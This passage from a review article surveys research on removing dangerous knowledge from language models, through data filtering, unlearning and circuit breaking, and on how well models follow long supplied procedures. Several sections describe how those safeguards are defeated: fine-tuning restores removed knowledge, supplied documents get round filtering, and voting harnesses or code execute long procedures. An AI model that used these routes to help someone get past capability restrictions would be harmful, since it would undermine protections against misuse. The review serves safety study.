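2. A classifier, which is a small language model that the researchers trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It reads the documents that the blocklist has flagged and decides which to remove.

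The strong filter skips the second stage and removes every document the blocklist flags, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. The weak filter is identical in the main phase but uses both stages in the final phase, where it removed only 4.96% because the classifier let through nearly half of the flagged documents. Even with both stages in both phases, filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

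Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. On the original test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second version of the test, they measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options together.

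| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers judged separately | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

When the models judged each answer separately, filtering reduced their scores to chance. On the multiple-choice version they still scored nine or ten points above chance, so EleutherAI's summary that the best filters bring the score near chance slightly overstates the effect. Filtering reduced general ability very little or not at all, which is surprising given that the blocklist removed about one document in eleven.

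However, the unfiltered model scored only 43%, so there wasn't much knowledge to remove. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models just far enough to pass 50% on the original test, and say the models are weaker than other open models of similar size.

The researchers also tried to replace the missing knowledge with falsehoods. They used another model to rewrite the relevant papers with errors, some subtle and some blatant, and added the results to the final phase of training. This made the models slightly slower to learn the real facts later, but it often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that even false documents taught the models the subject's vocabulary, which helped them guess.

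### How much training restores the knowledge

Anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it on the missing material, which puts the knowledge back into the weights. A prompt supplies the knowledge for only one conversation. Either way, the user must already have the material.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific papers, including the ones the test's makers had used to write its questions. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, had generally failed within a few hundred steps.

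The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not many. Each of these attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can easily run thousands. They think good text will be harder to get than computing power, since WMDP's developers reported spending over $200,000 on their tests and collections of papers. If they are right, users would be stopped by not having the text.

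Rathi and Radford (2026) made removal more precise in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data would with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they filtered whole documents, that fraction was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical examinations and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

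Rathi and Radford chose to filter tokens partly because a model can learn a lot from small fragments of text. GPT-2, an early language model, learned enough French from quotations in a few of its English training documents that people could get it to produce basic French with a suitable prompt.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the fifth of the training text most related to medicine. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. They measured how many tokens of medical text an attacker would have to fine-tune the model on for it to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model does.

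| Method, for a model with about 1 billion parameters | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

Suppression multiplied the attacker's work by about 20, and its advantage over plain filtering grew with the size of the model. But even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion the model had trained on, or the text of perhaps fifteen long novels. The measure is also less demanding than it may sound, because a model can become good at predicting the style and vocabulary of medical papers before it can answer medical questions. The suppressed model still did worse on such questions than the filtered one at the end of the longest attack.

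### The same questions with the answer supplied

These attacks change the weights. To test what a filtered model can do with information in its prompt, O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. They asked for questions that experts could answer unaided, and that other people would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Models can take the test closed-book, with only the question in the prompt, or open-book, with the abstract included too.

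The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book version but nearly as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book version. EleutherAI suggests that a small gap remained because a model may do best when it can combine what it reads with what it already knows. As *UnUnlearning* predicts, filtering had removed knowledge of the subject but not the ability to understand a text about it.

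The test is very easy by design, because the abstract always contains the answer and the model only has to find it. EleutherAI compares this to a search tool that always returns the right page. Real users would have to find the right documents themselves, and a serious task might depend on dozens of them, some of which contradict each other. The results do not show that a filtered model could plan or carry out such a task. The test also does not supply a procedure as a list of steps, or measure how much models gain from instructions in ordinary work.

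O'Brien and colleagues add that an attacker who can connect a model to a search tool could also search without the model, so the model would probably add little. This is plausible when the answer is a single fact in the first paragraph of a search result. It is less convincing when the useful material is long and technical, because many people use language models to explain such material.

The open-book result partly helps a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train one model without the sensitive material, keep that material in a separate database, and give only approved researchers a version connected to it. It would then be restricting access to documents, a much more familiar task than controlling what a model says. This protects only material that the public can't find elsewhere, since other users could still paste in whatever they have.

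### Circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues did find a way to make their models fail the open-book test. Circuit breaking acts on the lists of numbers that a model passes from layer to layer as it processes text. The builder adds small trainable parts to several layers, six in this case, and trains them on two collections of text:

- For harmless text, the additions must leave the numbers as they were.
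- For text about the forbidden subject, they must turn the numbers in a direction at right angles to the original one, so that later layers can't use the information.

A filtered model fails a closed-book question because it lacks the answer. A model with circuit breaking has trouble even when the user puts the answer in the prompt, because processing text about the subject triggers the disruption. Of the five conditions, circuit breaking targets execution, the model's ability to use the information it is given. It therefore complements filtering, and models with both resisted the open-book questions.

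A variant of circuit breaking adds latent adversarial training. During training, an automated process alters the model's internal numbers to bring out the forbidden knowledge, and the model learns to resist these changes. Overall, the variant performed about as well as plain circuit breaking.

Fine-tuning easily removes circuit breaking, and none of the defences the researchers tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information. A company can prevent fine-tuning by keeping its model's weights private and not letting customers fine-tune it, so circuit breaking is more useful in such a model than in one that anyone can download.

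### Unlearned models that can't use what they read

Ordinary unlearning often disrupts a model by accident, in a way similar to what circuit breaking does on purpose. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) tested six unlearning methods on Google's Gemma-2B-IT and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They used a standard benchmark of questions about invented authors, whom a model can know about only from being trained on their profiles. The researchers trained the models on all the profiles, made them unlearn 5%, and asked about that 5% with and without a passage containing the answer.

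Peng and colleagues use the term "contextual utility" for a model's ability to use forgotten information when somebody provides it. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. The table gives results for the three methods that otherwise best balanced forgetting with general usefulness. The last column refers to a repair that the researchers devised.

| Model | Unlearning method | No passage | With the passage | With the passage, after the repair |
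|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Gemma | RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Gemma | UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Qwen | NPO | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Qwen | RMU | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Qwen | UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

RMU, which pushes the model's internal activations for the material to be forgotten towards random values, removed the knowledge most thoroughly and did the most damage. In one example, Gemma was given a passage saying that an author called Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi, and was asked where she grew up and how this might have influenced her writing. After RMU, it answered with strings of meaningless syllables. After NPO, which trains the model to avoid its old answers, it wrote fluently that she grew up in Tokyo.

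The likely explanation is that most methods penalise the model for producing the forgotten content, whether it recalls that content or reads it. UNDIAL, which trains the model towards new answers instead of only penalising the old ones, did less damage. It also forgot less, as measured by its scores without the passage.

This is a defect for ordinary users. If a company deletes a customer's records from its model at her request, neither she nor the company wants the model to fail when she later pastes one of those records into a prompt and asks for a summary. A reader who asks about a chapter of a book he owns could have the same trouble if the model has unlearned the book for copyright reasons.

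Peng and colleagues repaired the damage by adding a term to the quantity that unlearning tries to make as small as possible:

−a·F + b·R + c·C

F is the model's error on the material to forget, R is its error on the material to keep, and C measures how far its answers differ from the original model's when the passage is in the prompt. The weights a, b and c set the importance of each. Because F has a minus sign, training makes the model worse at recalling the forgotten material, while the other two terms preserve its other abilities and its ability to answer from the passage. After the repair, every method scored at least 0.95 with the passage, but the models forgot slightly less. With NPO on Gemma, for example, the score without the passage rose from 0.19 to 0.25.

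Someone trying to restrict a dangerous capability might prefer to leave the damage in place. *UnUnlearning* argues that unlearning can't prevent a user from restoring knowledge through the prompt, but RMU largely did prevent it here, at least for facts that a prompt stated outright. The two findings are compatible because *UnUnlearning* assumes exact removal, and RMU's removal is far from exact. A model that had never read about Hina Ameen could easily repeat that she grew up in Karachi if the prompt said so. A cruder method can therefore block supplied knowledge better than one that meets the privacy definition perfectly, because it also damages the model's ability to read the prompt.

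Builders have several reasons not to rely on this damage. The test used isolated facts about imaginary people, whereas a real subject shares much of its vocabulary with permitted ones, so a block on reading about it could easily spread to them. The passages in the published examples also name the forgotten author, so it is unclear whether the damage would extend to a description that omits the name, such as "a big striped cat". Fine-tuning also reverses unlearning quickly, as Glarou and Jaggi's experiment with 0.15 million tokens illustrates. A builder who wants a model to fail on supplied information would do better to train for that deliberately and test it, as with circuit breaking, than to hope for a side effect.

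### Absent and hidden knowledge

If a model's builder has removed the knowledge needed for a restricted task, users have to obtain it elsewhere and put it in the prompt to get round the restriction. The argument about supplied procedures concerns this case. The builder has a bigger problem if the knowledge is only suppressed, because users then don't need to have it already and can learn it by getting the model to reveal it.

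A high score on an open-book test can't show whether the facts were missing from the model's weights or only suppressed, since the prompt contains the answer either way. A better test is to fine-tune the model on text unrelated to the subject. Such text can't teach the missing facts, so if the model's score recovers, the facts must already have been in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues did this with Wikipedia articles. Models protected only by circuit breaking soon regained their biology scores, but the filtered models did not.

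| | Absent knowledge | Hidden knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| What the user needs | The facts themselves | A way to make the model reveal them |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Doesn't restore it | Can restore it |
| Example in *Deep Ignorance* | Filtered models | Unfiltered models with circuit breaking |

In practice, a model can combine knowledge retained from training with knowledge supplied in the prompt. Filters miss documents, as the French text left in GPT-2's training data shows, and a few facts in a prompt may help the model use others it retained. A model can also work out things that were in neither its training data nor the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues warn that it is hard to predict what a model will infer from a set of harmless facts, so a developer can't always know whether removing a document will stop the model from reaching the document's conclusion.

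Filtering also works better for some capabilities than for others. O'Brien and colleagues contrast their results with attempts to remove toxic language from training data, which sometimes left models easier to manipulate. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in only a small share of the training documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which require no special knowledge. If they are right, the knowledge easiest to remove is also the easiest to supply again, because facts from a small number of documents can usually fit in a prompt. Skills that a model learns from its training data as a whole would be much harder to put in a prompt, but developers can't filter them out either.

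## How reliably models carry out procedures they are given, 2025 to 2026

In the open-book tests, a model only had to find a fact in a passage, but a supplied procedure may have hundreds of steps. Each step may use the result of an earlier one, so a single mistake can spoil the final answer. Since 2025, several research groups have given models complete procedures for simple puzzles and sums and checked how far they get. These tasks require no outside knowledge and no safeguard blocks them, so a failure suggests that the model did not meet the execution condition.

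### The Tower of Hanoi with its solution in the prompt

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 disks, 255 for 8 and 1,023 for 10.

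Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* to test reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens per attempt and examined 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Claude was nearly perfect with 5 disks, but models began to fail at about 8, and accuracy fell to almost zero at larger sizes.

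Shojaee and colleagues then added the solution algorithm to the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and one other puzzle. The models only had to carry out the steps, but they did no better, and their accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers found this surprising, because working out a solution should take far more computation than following one. They concluded that reasoning models are limited in their ability to follow logical steps.

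However, the models probably knew the algorithm already. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) points out that the models follow the correct plan for many moves before they go wrong. If they did know the algorithm, the prompt gave them a procedure they already had. The experiment is good evidence that models make mistakes in long procedures, but it doesn't show how much a procedure helps a model that lacks it.

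With 10 disks, Claude made more than 100 correct moves before its first error, but with 12 disks it made its first error before move 50. If every move carried the same risk of error, the first error would come at the same point on average in both puzzles.

### Whether the answers were simply too long

Critics of the Apple experiment objected that it tested how long an answer models could produce. The number of moves grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle, so the full solution to a large one may not fit within the model's output limit.

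A rough calculation suggests that the 64,000-token limit explains failures only on the largest puzzles. If a move takes ten tokens to write, 8 disks need about 2,550 tokens and 10 disks about 10,230. The first puzzle to exceed the limit would be 13 disks, which needs nearly 82,000. Shojaee and colleagues also report that the models mostly stopped well short of the limit, and that near the point of collapse they wrote less as the puzzles got harder. Even so, models may cut an attempt short when the full answer would be very long.

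In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether output limits explain why models fail on larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position the last one had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still had trouble at about 8 disks, so they concluded that output limits were only part of the cause. They made just ten attempts at each size, so the exact threshold is uncertain. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble from 4 disks. The copies often avoided illegal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

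The same researchers found that Shojaee and colleagues had wrongly counted some unsolvable puzzles as failures in the Apple study. In River Crossing, another of the study's puzzles, the player ferries pairs of people across a river under certain rules. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which took up to 200 correct moves. The hardest versions had only 4 or 5 pairs and a boat for three. The number of steps is therefore a poor way to compare the difficulty of different puzzles.

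### Small errors over many steps

Short requests don't remove the main difficulty of a long procedure, which is that every step has to be right. If each step independently has a probability p of being right, and nothing corrects a mistake, the chance of completing n steps is p^n. For the Tower of Hanoi this gives:

| Chance of getting one move right | 5 disks, 31 moves | 8 disks, 255 moves | 10 disks, 1,023 moves |
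|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 7.7% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97.5% | 90% |

A model that gets 99 moves in 100 right would do well on most tests, but it would solve the 10-disk puzzle only about once in 30,000 attempts. A small error rate could therefore produce a collapse like the one Apple found.

Sinha and colleagues rearrange the calculation to find the length of task that a model completes half the time, which is ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p), where p is the model's accuracy per step. This length is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so an improvement of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times as long. A builder who relies on a model's mistakes to stop long procedures could therefore lose that protection with a slightly better model.

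To test whether the error rate stays constant, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that almost any model can do once. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the researchers name a word, and the model adds its number to a running total. If "apple" is worth 14 and "river" is worth −30, a total of 50 becomes 64 after "apple" and then 34 after "river".

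Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But without a chain of thought, even the best model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the total within 15 turns. The models' error rate also rose as the task went on.

One cause was the length of the text, and another was the model's own earlier mistakes. The researchers found the second by rewriting the record of the model's earlier answers. Very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100 when every earlier answer was correct, but they made more new mistakes when the researchers inserted wrong answers. This is probably because training teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has begun, and a text full of mistakes tends to contain more. Neither greater size nor prompting ordinary models to write a chain of thought prevented this. But Qwen3 models trained to think before answering were just as accurate at turn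 100 even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and measured the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even very large models managed no more than six words. With one, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps, and Gemini's one in 540. But a model can add numbers in any order or in groups, which makes a sum more forgiving than a procedure like the Tower of Hanoi, where each move depends on the position left by the one before.

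### How noise could build up inside a model

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) explains the collapse without assuming any failure of reasoning. At each step of a simple procedure, the model needs to attend to only a few tokens, such as two digits and a carry, but it also gives a little weight to tokens that don't matter. These small errors add up over a long text, and once their total crosses a threshold, the model produces a wrong token.

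From this they derive a formula for accuracy that has only two adjustable numbers. One, r, measures the noise, and the other, q, counts the ways in which the output could plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, the formula becomes:

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

Here c is the length of the task. The table compares this curve, for r = 0.0001, with a constant error rate that gives the same accuracy at length 100.

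| Length of task | Accumulating noise | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 96% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

When noise accumulates, accuracy stays almost perfect on short tasks but drops steeply as tasks get longer. A user who tested a procedure on small cases would therefore get little warning of the drop on large ones.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. In one task, the models had to give the first c moves of a Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks. The prompt included a rule for choosing which disk to move: write the move number in binary and find the position of the rightmost 1. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, where the rightmost 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. The disks had random labels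 so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy still collapsed on long sequences, following the curve. The version of the formula that assumes a constant, independent error rate did not fit the data well, so calculations like the 0.003% above are only rough guides.

The new formula failed completely in one case, ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers suspected that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they told it to split the numbers into digits and follow one fixed method, its results matched the curve. A supplied procedure can thus make a model more predictable even on a task it could already do.

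A good fit doesn't prove that noise in attention is the cause, since other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. But the researchers have some more direct evidence from multiplication. They wrote a prompt that labeled each digit with its place in the number, which should help the model attend to the right digits. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with this prompt than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. The wording of a procedure can therefore affect how far a model gets with it, even if the calculation is the same.

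### Fifteen models on 55,000 procedures

The largest of these tests uses short arithmetic programs written out as numbered steps. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 models a procedure and two starting numbers, and asked for the final result. Here is one of their procedures, worked through for the starting numbers 6 and 2:

| Step | Instruction | Result |
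|---|---|---|
| Start | S1 = 6, S2 = 2 | |
| 1 | S3 = S1 + S2 | 8 |
| 2 | S4 = S3 − S2 | 6 |
| 3 | S5 = S4 ÷ S2 | 3 |
| 4 | S6 = S5 × S3 | 24 |
| 5 | S7 = S6 − S4 | 18 |

The 55,000 examples used procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Averaged over the models, the first answer was correct 63% of the time for 5-step procedures and 20% of the time for 95-step procedures.

The study also varied the look-back, which is how far back a step's inputs can come from. Step 5 in the example needs S4, a value from three steps earlier. Average accuracy fell by about 24 percentage points when the look-back increased from the immediately preceding value to as many as seven values back. A long procedure is therefore easier to execute if each step uses only recent results.

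Some of the decline came from missing answers rather than wrong sums. The share of attempts that contained any readable answer fell by about 25 points between the shortest and longest procedures, which could account for up to 25 of the 43 points of lost accuracy. Models also left out more steps as the procedures got longer. They very rarely gave a correct answer after an incorrect one.

The benchmark counts an answer as correct only if it agrees with the reference value to three decimal places, even when a long chain of multiplications produces numbers above 10^190. People following a recipe or a repair manual don't face numbers like these. Accuracy was about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division.

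Anyone can download all 15 models, which range from 1.5 billion parameters to 1.1 trillion (Kimi K2.5). Panda and colleagues tested no closed commercial models, so the averages leave out the model families that most people use. The averages also predate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The averages also don't give an error rate per step for language models in general. If every model had the same constant error rate, 63% accuracy on 5 steps would imply that about 9% of steps go wrong. Accuracy on 95 steps would then be about 0.015%, but it was 20%, which implies an error rate of only 1.7%. A mixture of good and bad models could produce both averages. If a fifth of the models never made a mistake and the rest got 11.7% of steps wrong, average accuracy would be 63% on 5 steps and 20% on 95, even though no model had an error rate close to 1.7%.

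The models differed widely. Two of the smaller ones performed poorly at every procedure length, while six, including Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, lost more than 55 points between the shortest and longest procedures. Someone judging a restriction needs figures for the particular model, preferably on procedures similar to the one that causes concern.

### Voting on every step

Instead of waiting for a more accurate model, a user can ask for each step several times and take the most common answer. Suppose each attempt at a step is wrong 1% of the time, and a majority of three attempts decides the result. In the worst case, any two wrong attempts agree with each other, so the majority is wrong whenever at least two of the three are. The probability of this is:

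3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

The error per step falls from 1% to about 0.0298%. This raises the chance of completing all 1,023 moves of the 10-disk Tower of Hanoi from about 0.003% to about 74%, but requires three times as many attempts.

This assumes that errors are independent, both between attempts at the same step and between steps. If a model instead always got the same 10 moves wrong and the other 1,013 right, its average accuracy would still be 99%, but voting would not correct those 10 moves, and the model would never solve the puzzle. Dependence between steps can also help. If a model misunderstood the instructions in one run out of 100 and got every move wrong, but made no mistakes in the other 99, its accuracy per move would again be 99%, and it would solve the puzzle 99% of the time without voting.

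### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave the work to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model that doesn't write a long chain of thought. An ordinary program managed the process:

1. It sends the model the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model knows nothing else about the earlier moves.
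2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The program discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. It keeps asking until one reply has three more votes than any other.
5. It accepts that reply and uses the new position in the next request.

At an error rate of one in 1,000, close to what they measured for short replies, the chance of making all these moves correctly without voting would be about 1 in 10^456. Their formula gives a 35% chance of success if the winning answer must lead by two votes, and 99.9% if it must lead by three. The actual run made no errors.

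The required lead only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long procedures stay affordable if the steps are small. But Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost grows exponentially with the number of steps in each request, because two long replies rarely agree in every detail.

Before the full run, they tested the assumption that errors are independent by running the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and no move went wrong both times. In the full run, a few moves were unusually difficult for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding replies that were too long or badly formatted helped with these moves. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were much more likely to contain errors. When the program tried to repair badly formatted replies instead of rejecting them, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than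 would be expected if errors were independent.

The program here stores the results and decides what the model receives, like the program that fed symbols to Llama in the proof of universality. Anyone who can write it could also write one that solves the Tower of Hanoi without a model. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, and say they chose the puzzle to test execution. Their method would be more useful for a long procedure whose steps need a model's understanding of language. But somebody must first divide the procedure into steps so small that the model is more likely to give the right answer than any single wrong one, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open how many important tasks allow this.

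Most chatbot users don't have such a program, but anyone with paid API access to a model could write one. The run took at least three replies per move, or more than three million in total, so a builder could prevent it by limiting the number of requests. At the same rate, a 10-disk puzzle would need only about 3,100 replies.

### Steps that go wrong every time

The case in which the same 10 moves always fail is realistic. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) studied Checkers Jumping, the other puzzle for which Apple had supplied the algorithm. A row contains n red pieces and n blue pieces, with one empty space between the two colours. The colours must change places by sliding into the space or jumping over a piece of the other colour, and no piece may move backwards. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so 13 pieces of each colour need only 195.

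Pushkin and Abbé put the solution strategy in the prompt and compared several ways of running it. Asking for each move in a separate request, with no record of earlier moves, usually worked best. However, the model then cannot recover from a mistake, because each request starts from the position the last one produced and contains nothing to show if that position is wrong.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the risk of error was low at every move measured, so voting works well there. In Checkers Jumping, most moves were almost free of errors, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time. Adding votes on those moves makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

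The paper's own method, also called LEAD, lets the model look ahead on difficult moves. The program asks the model for the next move several times and accepts it if all the answers match. If they differ, it asks for the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one. It rejects any continuation that contradicts the moves already made, then chooses the current move by a vote among the rest. A wrong move may lead to an impossible position a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it.

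| Model and pieces of each colour | Moves | Separate requests | With voting | With LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 16 pieces of each colour 96% of the time but never solved the version with 15, which takes fewer steps. A single very difficult move can explain this result, but a formula based only on the number of steps can't.

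The difficult moves were mostly different for each model, so a user might get past them by combining several models' answers. LEAD looks ahead only when the first answers disagree, so if a model gave the same wrong answer every time, LEAD would accept it immediately.

A builder can therefore infer little from an average error rate about whether a particular procedure will run. One step that the model always gets wrong is enough to stop the procedure, but a user who identifies that step may be able to reword it, split it up or do it by hand.

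### Handing the steps to exact tools

The results above all come from models working without tools. In the newest experiment, *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026), gpt-oss-120b had exact tools for the arithmetic and only had to keep track of the steps and values. The task was to compute MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a 128-bit number that serves as its fingerprint. The calculation updates four large numbers over 64 rounds. The model had to call small tools 196 times in the right order, copying the four numbers correctly from one call to the next. A single wrong digit would almost certainly make the final result wrong.

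On one provider's servers, 34 runs produced a fingerprint, and 21 of those were correct. Another 71 runs stopped early, went into a loop or otherwise gave no answer. The headline success rate of 62% excludes these runs, and including them lowers it to 20%, although some were development runs that the researchers had aborted. Even 20% is higher than the roughly 14% that an independent error rate of 1% per call would give, and the model had to copy ten-digit numbers throughout. When a run that used exact tools produced a wrong fingerprint, the cause was always the model's bookkeeping. Most often it put the four numbers back in the wrong order after a round. Several long runs skipped rounds 40 to 47, another example of errors that cluster in one place.

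The same model's success rate fell sharply when its chain of thought from earlier turns was not kept in its input. Moving that text into the model's visible replies did not help, and those runs usually failed within the first 24 calls. Some providers' software doesn't accept the chain of thought as input, so two customers using the same model could get very different results with the same procedure. Pai and Xian, who work for a company that makes software for connecting models to tools, also replaced the exact tools with a second copy of the model and decided its answers by majority vote. The two copies could compute the fingerprint together, and most of the failures still came from bookkeeping.

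### What a code interpreter changes

A code interpreter is a tool that runs a program and returns its output. With one, the model can submit the whole procedure as a single program instead of making 196 separate calls. The computer then executes the steps, with an error rate of practically zero at this scale.

Panda and colleagues wrote a Python program of about 20 lines to get the correct answer to each of the 55,000 examples in their test. The program reads the same numbered steps the models received and carries them out. A model that can run code could write a similar program, or rewrite the steps as code, and it would then hardly matter whether there were 5 steps or 95.

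When a model writes a program instead of carrying out the steps itself, the number of places where it can make a mistake depends on the length of the program instead of the number of steps. A program of about five lines can print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks, by applying the rule for n disks to the n − 1 smaller ones. If the model has a 99% chance of getting each line right, the program is correct about 95% of the time, whether there are 10 disks or 20. The model can also run the program on 3 disks first and check the seven moves. Pushkin and Abbé cite a reply to *The Illusion of Thinking* reporting that the same models could write a Python function that produces the complete solution. Raju and Netrapalli say that language models can easily write code for the tasks in their tests.

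The 2025 results are therefore a poor basis for a restriction. They show that a model without tools may fail to follow a long procedure correctly, but it can carry out many of the same procedures by running code. Even if the product has no code interpreter, the user could run a program the model writes elsewhere.

A code interpreter helps most when the user has instructions in ordinary language and can't program. The model translates the instructions into a program, a short task it can do fairly reliably, and the computer carries out the long procedure. But a mistake in the translation will affect the whole run, and a user who can't read the program may not notice it.

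An interpreter can execute only an effective method, in which every step is exact. Sinha and colleagues give the example of choosing a flight. A program can compare prices and add up travel times, but judging whether an airline's reviews are good enough needs a person or a model. The program can send such steps back to the model one at a time, with voting if necessary. The model can then make the errors discussed above, but only on those steps. Voting is also less effective for judgements, because two sound ones may differ in wording or substance, and the user often has no independent way to tell which is right.

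## How much supplied instructions add on practical tasks, 2023 to 2026

The tests with puzzles and sums used procedures that somebody had already written out in full. In practical work, people often have only part of a procedure, or can do a task without being able to explain how, so the conditions of possession and statability are harder to meet. Since 2023, researchers have measured how much written instructions improve models' work on permitted tasks, from translation to data analysis. The results are only indirect evidence about restricted functions, because no safeguard blocks these tasks and nobody has deliberately removed the relevant knowledge from the models.

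### A grammar book in the prompt

In an early test, Machine Translation from One Book (2023), Tanzer and co-authors put a grammar of Kalamang into models' prompts and asked them to translate between Kalamang and English. Linguists have documented Kalamang only recently, and the models had not learned it in training. The results suggested that a model could learn to translate a language from a written description of it. More than half of the world's languages have both a grammar and a dictionary, so the method looked widely useful.

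The Kalamang grammar, about 500 pages long, contains both explanations of how the language works and more than 1,000 example sentences with English translations. The original test did not separate the two. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), Aycock, Stap and colleagues split the book into examples and explanations and gave each part to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of letters and words it shared with a correct translation.

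| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Kalamang | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples take up less than a fifth of the book, but Gemini translated into English as well with the examples alone as with the whole book. When translating into Kalamang, it scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book than with the examples. That difference shrank to 0.7 when the researchers formatted the same examples more neatly and labelled each part of a word. They could also predict a prompt's score from the share of the test sentences' words that appeared in it. The explanations alone still doubled the score into Kalamang, probably because they mention many Kalamang words in passing.

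Supplied text can also lower a model's score. Gemini already had some ability in Guarani, a language of Paraguay, and scored 26.6 when translating into it unaided. It scored 22.2 with a whole Guarani grammar in the prompt, and 19.3 with only the grammar's explanations.

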